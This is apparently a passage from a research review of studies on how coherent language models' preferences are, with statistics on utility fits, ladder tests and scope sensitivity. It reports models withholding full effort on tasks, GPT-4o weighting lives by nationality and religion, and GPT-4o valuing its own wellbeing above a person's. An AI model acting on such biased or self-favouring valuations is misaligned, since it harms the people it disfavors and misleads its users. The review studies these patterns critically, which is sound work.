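Even a perfect score on these tests would only show that one kind of stated choice is consistent with another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether utilities affect how well models work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out forced choices, so the rankings were coherent by that measure. But a panel of three language models, which couldn't see the incentives, preferred the work done for the high-utility outcome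 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

An expected-utility maximizer that valued both outcomes might produce equally good work for either by doing its best each time, but these models were not doing their best. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the panel preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. Putting a high-utility outcome at stake also did not improve the work compared with having no outcome at stake. The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat the no-outcome version only 40.5% of the time.

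The paper's conclusion that coherent stated preferences are not evidence of motivation is well supported for writing quality but may not extend to every action. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom the paper cites, found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Giving advice is more like answering a forced choice than writing a better essay is, which may be why preferences predict advice but not essay quality.

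### Budget choices

Economists can also test consistency without first estimating utilities. They vary prices and look for contradictions in what someone buys. Suppose a shopper with $12 buys 2 apples and 5 oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. When the prices swap, the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 oranges. Each time, the shopper spent all $12 when the other basket would have cost only $9. No utility function that values more fruit can explain both purchases.

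The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids contradictions like this, including those that arise through a chain of purchases. Afriat's theorem states that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains them. Most studies also measure how severe the violations are with the *critical cost efficiency index*, the largest fraction by which every budget can be multiplied to make the contradictions disappear. This shopper's index is 9/12, or 0.75. A score of 1 normally means full consistency, although *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that GARP can fail at a score of 1 when a rejected basket costs exactly as much as the chosen one.

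*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) was an early application to language models, with 25 budget decisions in each area it tested. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to moral opinions, using a survey of five statements, each rated from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model chose among 100 sets of five ratings. "Prices" determined how much it had to give up on one statement to move its rating of another. Seror compared each model's consistency with the consistency of 1,000 simulated models choosing at random from the same menus.

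Only 7 of the 39 models passed at the 5% significance level. About two would pass by chance if all 39 chose at random, so there is some real consistency, but not much. GPT-4o did not pass, although its utilities predicted 92% of held-out choices among the 500 outcomes. About 30% of the random simulations scored at least as high as GPT-4o.

Size didn't help among the Llama models that Seror tested. Llama 3.2 1B passed, while the 3B and 90B versions scored lower than at least 97% of their random simulations. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.250 and the 405B version 0.231.

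These results are weaker evidence against coherent values than they appear. Choosing from a menu of 100 rows of numbers is much harder than choosing between a kayak and a horse. Several models repeatedly chose "Option 1", and one noted that its selection was random. A model that was indifferent among the options would also look random. Seror thinks the raw scores are probably lower bounds, because the 100 options might not include the one a consistent model would want. Still, the contrast with Mazeika and colleagues' results shows that consistency on simple pairs does not guarantee consistency on complicated menus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also finds that results from such tests vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

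### Risky choices within a model family

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, allow a closer comparison of sizes, with tests of risky choice on two pairs of related models. Each question offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, and the model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers fitted the formula

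V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. This is the expected utility of an agent that values a return of x at x − βx². All 12 models they tested were risk-averse.

| Model | Transitivity | Fit of the formula (R²) | Stability when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.886 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.763 |
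| Qwen3 8B | 0.957 | 0.889 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.322 |

In both pairs, the larger model was more transitive and closer to expected utility. This supports the trend Mazeika and colleagues found, though two pairs of post-trained models aren't enough to establish whether size is the cause.

The last column shows the opposite trend, with larger models doing worse. It measures whether the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when a clearly worse third portfolio is added to the menu. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence. The larger models' lower scores may be partly a side effect of decisiveness. Among the seven open models, those whose odds responded most sharply to differences in utility generally scored lowest on this measure, and sharper odds leave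 more room for large shifts.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a chosen level of risk aversion. On new menus, the fit rose from 0.886 to 0.999 for a nearly risk-neutral target and to 0.994 for a more cautious one, both above the 70-billion-parameter model's 0.939. This is unsurprising because the training rewarded exactly what the test measures, but it means a model can come very close to expected-utility behaviour in a narrow area without being larger.

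## A test that strengthens one option step by step

When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between a car and a sum of money, it took the car at $1,000 and the money at $10,000. The reverse would have made no sense, because a larger sum can't make the money less attractive. *Incoherent Values?*, a 2026 preprint, turns this idea into a general test. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it should prefer A+ to B. If it picks B over A+, its preferences form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

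The cycle rate in the 500-outcome study came from random triples of outcomes, which seldom include two versions of the same thing. A model could therefore rank hundreds of unrelated outcomes consistently and still contradict itself when one of them gets slightly better.

### Building and auditing the ladders

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a *ladder* of seven steps, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions. One ladder is built around "A human is happy for ten minutes" and keeps the duration fixed. The person's happiness ranges from a faint flicker of contentment on the bottom step to the happiest they have ever felt on the top step, to the point of laughter, tears or an irrepressible smile.

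The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for changes in quality or intensity, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one, and ruled out changes in number, such as from one generator to five. They also excluded outcomes that differ only in amount, including cash sums from $1 to $100 million. They dropped yes-or-no events, such as the abolition of the Electoral College, and outcomes with no obviously better direction, such as growth in the number of Hindus. The experiment therefore tests coherence but not scope sensitivity.

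GPT-5.5 then audited 146 candidate ladders in three ways:

- It chose between every two steps of a ladder, in both orders, and had to pick the better one at least 95% of the time.
- It had to put all seven steps, shuffled and relabelled, into exactly the intended order.
- It judged, ten times for each move up the ladder, whether the change affected only the intended property.

The researchers kept the 100 ladders that passed all three checks, but the last check was lenient. It removed a ladder only if GPT-5.5 objected to at least four of the six moves in all ten trials. Only 9 of the 146 ladders drew no objection to any move, so at least 91 of the final 100 may change something besides the intended property at some point.

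This matters less if the better step is still clearly better, and the tested models picked the intended step 97.3% of the time on average when given two from the same ladder. So when one of these models violates a ladder's order, its answer is usually inconsistent with its own choices between steps as well as with the researchers' ranking.

### Reading a curve

In the main test, each model compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements from the same list of outcomes, such as one alligator being saved from death. The model answered each pair 20 times, ten in each order. A step's *win rate* is the share of answers that favour it over the comparison statement, and the seven win rates against one statement form a curve. The 100 ladders and 30 statements give 3,000 curves and about 420,000 answers per model.

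The researchers use three main measures:

- *Strict monotonicity* is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.
- *Isotonic R²* is how closely a curve follows the nearest curve that moves in only one direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The researchers fit a rising curve and a falling one and keep the better result, so a curve that falls all the way also scores 1.
- The *Jonckheere–Terpstra test*, or trend test, checks whether the answers favour higher steps more often than chance would explain. It looks only for upward trends.

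Four invented curves show how the measures differ:

| Curve | Win rate at steps 1 to 7 (%) | Strict monotonicity | Isotonic R² | Upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean switch | 0, 0, 0, 50, 100, 100, 100 | Pass | 1 | Yes |
| Small dips | 5, 20, 35, 30, 70, 90, 85 | Fail | 0.996 | Yes |
| Drop at the top | 0, 0, 0, 50, 100, 100, 50 | Fail | 0.86 | Yes |
| Flat | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | Pass | Undefined | No |

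GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a Chinese open model, failed the test when it compared the happiness ladder with saving the alligator. It chose happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh step, the most intense happiness of a person's life, than at the slightly weaker sixth.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that pooling a model's answers produced a transitive order that matched none of the model's individual sets of choices. An average over thousands of ladder comparisons could likewise rise smoothly even if many individual curves didn't, so it helps to look at the curves one at a time.

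The repeated answers add less information than the same number of independent answers would. The researchers set each model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. As Buchanan and Foster explain, choices at zero temperature show the order of a model's preferences but not their strength, because the model always gives its top-scoring answer. Ten identical prompts therefore mostly produce ten identical answers, at least when the model doesn't reason first. The trend test treats these repetitions as independent, so it finds significant trends too easily.

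### Scores with and without reasoning

The preprint tests ten models in 16 configurations, six of them both with and without reasoning. Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5%. GLM-4.5 Base, which had no post-training, scored lowest at 10.1%, and Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 80.1%. The results look much more orderly on the other two measures. Isotonic R² averaged 0.93, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend.

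The rate of strict monotonicity is low partly because a single reversal fails the whole curve. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had a 92% chance of not lowering the win rate, about 60% of curves would pass. Models still clearly respond to the steps. A simple regression that used the step number predicted held-out choices better than chance for 95.1% of the combinations of ladder and model.

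| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
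| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models, by between 2 and 33 percentage points, and lowered it by about 9 points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 without it. This fits Tak and colleagues' finding that models from several families met the conditions of expected-utility theory more often when reasoning, although the large gains here are all within one family. The researchers also set different output limits in reasoning mode, allowing the GPT-5.4 models 150 or 200 tokens and most of the others 3,000.

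The researchers suggest that reasoning brings out a model's existing preferences rather than creating new ones, because it helped most in subjects where models were already fairly consistent. For GPT-5.4, reasoning raised strict monotonicity from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The comparison between models suggests the opposite, since Nano had the lowest score of the six and gained the most. Low-scoring subjects might also have ladders that reasoning can't help with, for example because the steps aren't clear improvements by the model's values.

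The gaps between subjects are large with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity averaged 38% on personal freedom, 40% on religion and 68% on life and species. With reasoning, it averaged 39%, 43% and 89%. The researchers point out that people disagree more about religion and freedom, so the training text may contain conflicting values that the models reproduce. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because only one of the 100 ladders covers religion, three cover personal freedom and four cover life and species. One or two unusual ladders could account for much of the difference.

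### How a flat curve passes

Strict monotonicity only requires that the option's win rate never fall from one step to the next, so a model can pass without responding to the steps at all. If a model always answered "A", the option would win half its comparisons at every step and the model would score 100%. A model that answered every question by coin flip would pass on only about 0.2% of curves, though its choices would be equally uninformative about its values.

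*Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of logic. A model can avoid contradicting itself by giving a low probability to both a statement and its negation. The paper attributes the larger Llama 3 model's lower rate of contradictions to abstaining more often rather than to better reasoning.

Opus 4.6's average curves are notably flat both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed the test without one. The same calculation for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning gives a minimum of 0.4%.

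The ranking would change if, to pass, a curve had to rise significantly as well as never fall. Opus 4.6 with reasoning would pass on at most 58.0% of curves, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning would pass on at least 58.6% and Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning on at least 61.5%. Each of these two minimums is the smallest possible overlap between the model's percentage of curves that rise significantly and its percentage that never fall.

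Opus 4.6 isn't necessarily ignoring the steps. It can tell them apart, since it picked the better of two steps from the same ladder at least 98% of the time in both modes. A model that values an animal's life much more than anyone's ten-minute mood should choose the alligator at every step, producing a flat curve. This comparison can therefore reveal incoherence only if the model makes an outright mistake. Comparison statements close in value to the ladder's middle step would make a better test, because a coherent model would have to change its choice partway up the ladder.

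Flat curves may also explain some of the benefit of reasoning. The share of curves with an upward trend fell in all six models when the researchers turned reasoning on, so some of the extra passes could come from models giving the same answer throughout a ladder. Flat curves can't explain all of Nano's improvement, because at least 35.0% of its curves rose significantly and never fell with reasoning, compared with at most 25.3% without it. For Mini and the full-size GPT-5.4, the published percentages don't show whether reasoning produced more curves of this kind.

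### When a falling curve is not a cycle

A fall in the win rate indicates circular preferences only if the rate drops from above 50% to below it. If a model chooses the sixth step over the alligator 90% of the time and the seventh step 85% of the time, it prefers both to the alligator, so there is no cycle. A drop from 100% to 50% is an intermediate case, in which the model prefers the sixth step to the alligator but seems indifferent between the alligator and the better seventh step. The researchers also define a measure of how often a curve crosses the 50% line more than once, which would come closer to counting cycles, but they don't include it in their main results.

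Even a model that followed Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian formula perfectly could have a falling curve. If the alligator has a mean utility of 0 and the sixth step has a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1, the model should pick the sixth step 92% of the time. If the seventh step has a mean of 2.5 but a variance of 4, the model should pick it only 87% of the time. The two studies' results are therefore less contradictory than they look, since a single utility function with some noise can fit most of a model's choices even when the model fails the stricter test.

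Buchanan and Foster found a similar split in their investment experiment. When their models compared portfolios directly, they almost always preferred the one with a higher return and less risk. But changing an option's position or adding a clearly worse option could alter how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. The ladder results fit this conclusion, since accuracy was 97.3% on direct comparisons and the score was much lower when every change in win rate counted.

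Models do better on a more forgiving measure. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models on three workplace dilemmas, each with five levels of rising stakes. In one, an AI support agent had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. Each model's score is the net change in its decisions between the lowest and highest stakes, divided by the total movement from level to level, with a correction for noise. A score of 1 means no reversals beyond what chance would produce.

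Of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, 22 scored at least 0.9. The "small dips" curve in the table above would score 0.8 without the correction, because its net rise is 80 points but its rises and falls add up to 100. With only 20 answers per step, the correction would treat the dips as noise and raise the score to 1. Some reversals were too large to dismiss as noise. For example, GPT-5.4 recommended the costlier plan less often as its price rose, then more often again at the highest price.

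A model whose decision rate stays the same as the stakes change also passes this test, but Libert and colleagues measure decisiveness separately, so a model that splits its answers evenly at every level scores low on that measure. They also tested five paraphrases of each situation and found that, with the stakes held fixed, rewording alone could change a model's decision rate by as much as 99 percentage points.

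The ladder experiment has no equivalent check on wording, even though each step up a ladder changes the text as well as the value of the outcome. Some reversals may be reactions to phrasing and would disappear if the step were reworded. They would still be a problem for anyone relying on the model's choices, but they would be evidence of sensitivity to wording more than of conflicting values. Testing several paraphrases of each step would help separate the two.

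### GLM-4.5 before and after post-training

The preprint's largest gap is between two versions of the same model. GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1%, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid, the post-trained version, scored 79.5% without reasoning and 70.7% with it. Size can't explain the difference, since both versions have the same number of parameters. The technical report *GLM-4.5* (2025) gives that number as 355 billion, with 32 billion active at a time, and describes post-training that included reinforcement learning.

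The 500-outcome study used only chat models, so it lacked this kind of comparison. The result suggests that post-training makes answers much more consistent. The researchers go further and say it strongly supports the view that a base model contains many possible personas and post-training selects one.

However, they tested the two versions differently. They required Hybrid to answer "A" or "B" but scored Base by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. If they used those probabilities directly, a change from 51.2% to 51.1% would count as a reversal. A model that had to choose a letter at zero temperature would give the same answer in both cases, so its curve would stay flat. Base would also almost never have two exactly equal win rates, so it could rarely pass with a flat curve.

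The other measures suggest that many of Base's reversals were small. Base had an isotonic R² of 0.964, one of the highest in the study, and a significant upward trend in 87.4% of its curves. If each move up a ladder had a 68% chance of raising the win rate, only 10% of curves would pass. The preprint's appendix instead attributes the combination of high R² and low monotonicity to a strong trend in the wrong direction. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the trend test, which counts only upward trends.

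The true effect of post-training could therefore be much smaller than 69 points, or close to it. The researchers could find out by scoring Hybrid's probabilities in the same way, or by converting Base's probabilities into letter choices. Without one of these checks, the persona explanation goes well beyond the evidence. A base model might also have fairly consistent preferences that shift its probabilities only slightly, because predicting the next letter of a document does little to push it toward strongly favoring one.

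### What remains of the case against scale

The researchers say their results don't support the claim that coherence emerges with size. Their main evidence is the GPT-5.4 family, in which Mini scored higher than both Nano and the full-size model, with and without reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes Mini as smaller than GPT-5.4. In *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, Willison (2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $15 for the full-size model, $4.50 for Mini and $1.25 for Nano, which suggest that Nano is the smallest of the three. The models' training may also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

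Some much smaller models also did well. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% and Ministral 3B scored 58.2%, both close to the 58.6% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Flat curves can't fully explain these scores, because at least 41.5% of Llama's curves and 41.8% of Ministral's rose significantly without ever falling. Under this stricter rule, GPT-5.4 without reasoning could have scored at most 41.3%, slightly less than either small model.

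The researchers conjecture that distillation may make preferences more coherent, which would explain Mini's result. A student model might learn its teacher's most typical answers and lose some of the irregularities around them. But the preprint gives no evidence about how OpenAI trained Mini, and if Nano was also distilled, its low score needs another explanation. One test would be to train students of several sizes from one teacher and compare them with models of the same sizes trained without a teacher. If the conjecture is right, the small models are weaker evidence against an effect of scale.

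Direct comparisons within a ladder, a simpler measure, show a different pattern, with the larger models in the GPT-5.4 family being more consistent, as the trend in Mazeika and colleagues' results would suggest. Without reasoning, Nano picked the better step 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and the full-size GPT-5.4 99.0%. With reasoning, the figures were 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4%. Ministral 3B had the lowest accuracy of all models tested this way, at 90.8%.

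In judgments of probability, which are beliefs rather than preferences, larger models also did better on a simple rule but no better on graded changes. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models' estimates moved in the right direction as some factor grew stronger. It included Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sells as its small, medium and large models. Haiku got the direction wrong 29.3% of the time, Sonnet 33.3% and Opus 29.2%. The simpler rule was that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Haiku broke it on 5% of items, and the other two made no errors.

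The ladder experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that every form of coherence improves with size. It doesn't overturn the correlation across 23 chat models in the 500-outcome study, because it tests fewer models, doesn't compare their scores with MMLU, and uses a stricter measure than the earlier cycle rate. It also can't establish how coherence usually changes with size, because 6 of the 16 configurations come from one family.

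It also doesn't cover the most capable systems now available. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon among that month's new releases. Repeating the whole experiment on them may not be possible, since users can't turn off reasoning in Fable 5.2.

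## How valuations respond to numbers of lives and sizes of harm

In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that the ponds affected 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The study became the standard example of *scope neglect* because the average answer rose by only a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

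None of these answers is wrong by itself, because each person saw only one number and there is no correct price for saving birds. Value also doesn't have to rise in proportion to quantity. Someone who pays $80 to save 2,000 birds is paying four cents a bird. At that rate, saving 200,000 birds would cost $8,000 and saving 200 million would cost $8 million, and it isn't irrational to refuse to pay $8 million.

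But this reply applies to a curve that flattens, and the bird payments are almost flat from the start, rising by about $4 for every tenfold increase in birds. A logarithmic curve drawn through the lowest and highest numbers would put the value of saving one bird at about $67. It's hard to believe many people would pay that, so the $80 probably expresses support for a good cause more than a valuation of 2,000 birds.

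Language models learn from text written by people, so they might learn scope neglect too. They might also learn to multiply.

### A logarithmic curve for lives

Mazeika and colleagues put numbers into their outcomes to see how valuations rise with quantity. They took a good, such as lives in a particular country, wrote outcomes for several quantities of it, and estimated a utility for each outcome from forced choices. (The ladder experiment excluded outcomes that differ only in amount, so it can't help here.) They then fitted a curve to each good:

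U(N) = a ln N + b

The curve U(N) = a ln N + b gives the utility of a quantity N. Since ln 1 is 0, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a measures scope sensitivity, and each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3a to the utility. For example, the curve closely fitted GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing.

An agent with this curve and the expected-utility property values saving 100 lives for certain as much as a coin flip between saving 1 life and saving 10,000.

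GPT-4o might not gamble this way, because utilities fitted to choices between sure outcomes don't necessarily predict choices between gambles. In the dollar gambles that Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues used, GPT-5.6 Sol was less cautious than logarithmic utility implies. Offering models the coin flip over lives would show whether they gamble this way when lives are at stake.

The slope is also hard to compare between models. Utilities have no natural unit, so doubling every utility doubles the slope without changing any preference. Expressing utilities in units of the model's own noise doesn't solve this, because the slope then rises whenever a model becomes more decisive, even if its relative valuations stay the same. A fairer measure would use fixed reference points. For example, researchers could divide the utility gained from a tenfold increase in lives saved by the difference in utility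 between receiving a kayak and saving one life.

### How a weak response to numbers inflates an exchange rate

An *exchange rate* is the number of units of one good that an agent values the same as one unit of another. Suppose goods X and Y have the same slope, and one unit of Y is worth Δb more than one unit of X. Some quantities of the two are equally good when

a ln N(X) + b(X) = a ln N(Y) + b(Y)

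Moving the logarithms to one side gives ln(N(X)/N(Y)) = Δb/a, and therefore

N(X)/N(Y) = exp(Δb/a)

The exchange rate depends on how much the agent favours Y and on how little it responds to numbers. Dividing by the slope a also cancels the arbitrary unit of utility, so exchange rates, unlike slopes, can be compared between models.

The table below shows how the rate changes when Δb stays at 0.5 and only the slope varies. The last column uses the Thurstonian formula with variances of 1. In every row, the model picks one Y over one X 64% of the time.

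| Slope a | Units of X worth one Y | How often the model picks 100 units over 10 of the same good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 56% |

The preference for Y is equally mild in every row, yet the exchange rate ranges from less than 2 to nearly 150. The bird payments work the same way. If people would pay $84 for 2,000 birds of a prettier species and $80 for 2,000 plain ones, the $4 difference equals the extra they would pay for ten times as many birds. A 5% difference in payment would then give an exchange rate of ten plain birds for one pretty one, making a mild preference look like extreme favouritism.

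Small slopes also magnify errors. If Δb is 0.5, give or take 0.2, the exchange rate lies between 1.3 and 2.0 when a is 1, but between 4.5 and 33 when a is 0.2. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates how many tokens an agent would give up for an environmental benefit, reports medians because its exchange rates are unbounded and skewed. Those rates are simple ratios, which become huge when the agent puts almost no weight on tokens. With a logarithmic curve, the ratio is exponentiated, so a small denominator inflates the exchange rate much more.

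Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose fitted curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. This removes goods whose utilities vary widely around the curve, but it keeps goods whose utilities barely respond to quantity. Suppose a model's utilities for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives in some country are 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The best-fitting slope is about 0.009 and the error is far below the cutoff, though the curve explains little of the variation. If the utilities for a second country were all 0.1 higher, the formula would give an exchange rate of 100,000 to 1. A screen based on the share of variation that the curve explains would exclude such goods.

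### GPT-4o's exchange rates between people

The most widely quoted results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates for GPT-4o, which valued roughly 10 American lives the same as one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives the same as one atheist life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an informal follow-up with a similar method, summarizes the original finding as about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. Nigerians ranked highest, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, four European nationalities, and Americans.

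Since ln 10 is about 2.3, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 means that Δb is about 2.3a, the same as the utility gained from a tenfold increase in lives. For GPT-4o, changing "Japan" to "the United States" lowered an outcome's utility by about as much as dividing the number of lives by ten. The size of that drop depends on the slope a. If a is 1 and the variances are 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 95% of the time. If a is 0.1, it would do so 56% of the time, which is hardly a preference. The paper's text reports the exchange rates without the slopes, so the 10 to 1 rate could describe either case.

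Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of these countries. This fits the small slope better, although training the model to treat nationalities equally could produce the same answer.

The cause of the headline figure affects what else we should expect from the model and how to fix it. If a hospital used a model that was indifferent between ten patients of one nationality and one of another, the harm to patients would be the same whether the cause was a large bias or a small slope. But a model with a small slope would also be nearly indifferent between ten Americans and one American, and removing its national preferences wouldn't fix that.

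Asking GPT-4o to choose between one American life and ten would help but might not settle the question. Models almost always pick the better of two versions of the same thing, as they did with the steps of a ladder. GPT-4o could reliably choose ten Americans over one and still respond weakly to numbers when the nationalities differ, because the difference in nationality makes the difference in number less salient. Researchers could estimate the slope separately for choices within and between countries. If the slope between countries were much smaller, a single fitted curve would describe both poorly.

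The results for AI wellbeing are harder to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, a unit from health economics in which a year in full health counts as one. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some people. The researchers call this a degree of selfishness. But it's unclear what a year of full health means for GPT-4o, and there is little reason to assume the slope is the same for people and AIs.

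If a model's valuations of two goods rise with the logarithm of quantity at different slopes, no single exchange rate between the goods holds at every quantity. Suppose a model values N years of its own wellbeing at 0.2 ln N + 0.5 and N years of a person's wellbeing at 0.5 ln N. It would choose its own wellbeing over the person's if offered one year of either, but the person's if offered six or more years of either. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one reciprocal rate, which would hide this switch.

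### One quantity at a time, or several together

An early, informal test looked for scope neglect in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The model had to estimate what percentage of revenue a company might reasonably spend to solve a problem that made each affected employee lose one working day a week. The share of the workforce affected varied between prompts, but the model gave the same answer for every share above 25%. Its answers also hardly changed when the problem prevented the affected employees from working at all. Asking for written reasoning didn't make the model more sensitive to scope.

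The pattern disappeared when the tester asked all the questions in one chat, starting with the smallest share. The model could then see its earlier answers, and it raised its figure as the problem grew. The test covered only one old model and one question about business spending, so it's weak evidence about how models value harm. But larger experiments have since found the same context effect.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* had models rate how winning or losing amounts from £0.20 to £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The researchers fitted a power curve, which makes the strength of the rating proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. With an exponent of 1, £12 would get 60 times the rating of £0.20. When each amount appeared in its own prompt, the exponents of nine post-trained models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, so £12 got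 between 1.04 and about 4.5 times the rating of £0.20. The usual estimate for people, based on their choices, is 0.88.

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts under other conditions:

| What the model could see | Exponent |
|---|---|
| One amount | about 0.16 to 0.20 |
| One amount, plus its own earlier ratings | about 0.34 to 0.56 |
| All the amounts together | 0.87 to 0.98 |

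The same two models' ratings can therefore be almost unaffected by quantity or almost proportional to it, depending on the prompt's layout. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the gambling sums with percentage changes in a share price. Ratings made in isolation also predicted the models' choices poorly. Both models nearly always took gambles that paid more on average than the sure sum, which they couldn't have done if £12 were worth little more to them than £0.20.

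People's judgments also become more proportional when they compare several outcomes at once, and each participant in the bird study saw only one number. A model that gives similar ratings to 10 deaths and 10,000 deaths in separate conversations might still choose well between them when it sees both. But good choices in direct comparisons may not carry over to separate judgments, which matters because most requests to a chat model concern one problem at a time. An assistant that advises a thousand charities separately could recommend a similar effort for each, however many people each one helps.

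The experiment provides less evidence about training. One base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07 for ratings made in isolation. This suggests that flat ratings don't require post-training, but the researchers treat their base-model result as preliminary. They also didn't test one model family at several sizes.

### Whether larger models respond more to numbers

No published study appears to have estimated the slope for numbers of lives across a series of model sizes. Mazeika and colleagues had most of what they needed to do this, because they tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and their method produces a slope for every good. But they plotted coherence, not scope sensitivity, against MMLU scores, and their charts show exchange rates only for GPT-4o.

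In another test, models chose between $1,000 now and some multiple of it after 1 to 60 months. Their choices showed how much future money each model valued the same as $1,000 today. As MMLU scores rose, a hyperbolic curve fitted these values better and an exponential one fitted worse. A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then slowly, so it leaves more value in the distant future than an exponential that starts out equally steep. People also tend to discount this way, so more capable models had more human-like curves. However, this result is about delay rather than numbers of lives or sizes of harm, and it concerns the shape of the curve more than its steepness.

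#### The Moral Machine

The largest study of model size and life-and-death choices uses the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. People from 233 countries and territories made 40 million such choices in the original experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, whose official or estimated sizes range from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters.

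The dilemmas vary nine factors, including age, species, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether a group has more or fewer members. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it changed the probability of a choice on average. This gives every model nine numbers, and Takemoto measured the straight-line distance between them and the nine numbers for people. The distance shrank as models grew:

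D ∝ S^(−0.10)

D is the distance and S is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people. Size explains half of the variation, and the trend remains after controlling for model family, release date and reasoning. Models that reason at length are also closer to people, especially among the smaller models.

This result is not evidence of growing scope sensitivity, because the analysis of scaling uses only the total distance, and the effect of group size is just one of the nine numbers behind it. A supplementary table lists that effect separately for each model. Suppose a model differs from people by 0.3 on group size and 0.4 on species, and matches them on everything else. Its total distance is 0.5. If a larger version also matches people on species, the distance falls to 0.3, even though its response to group size hasn't changed.

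Models could give less weight to the number of lives as their choices become more like people's. A small model that always saved the larger group, for example, would have to start making exceptions to match people, who sometimes put other things first. Takemoto's table is public, so anyone could plot the group-size effect against model size. The plot would show whether models favor the larger group, but not how steeply their valuations rise between 10 lives and 10,000, because the factor compares only "more" with "fewer".

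Takemoto also preferred chat models to base models, which often gave unusable answers. As with the coherence trend, the larger models may differ from the smaller ones in post-training as well as size.

#### Choices that reverse when the consequences change

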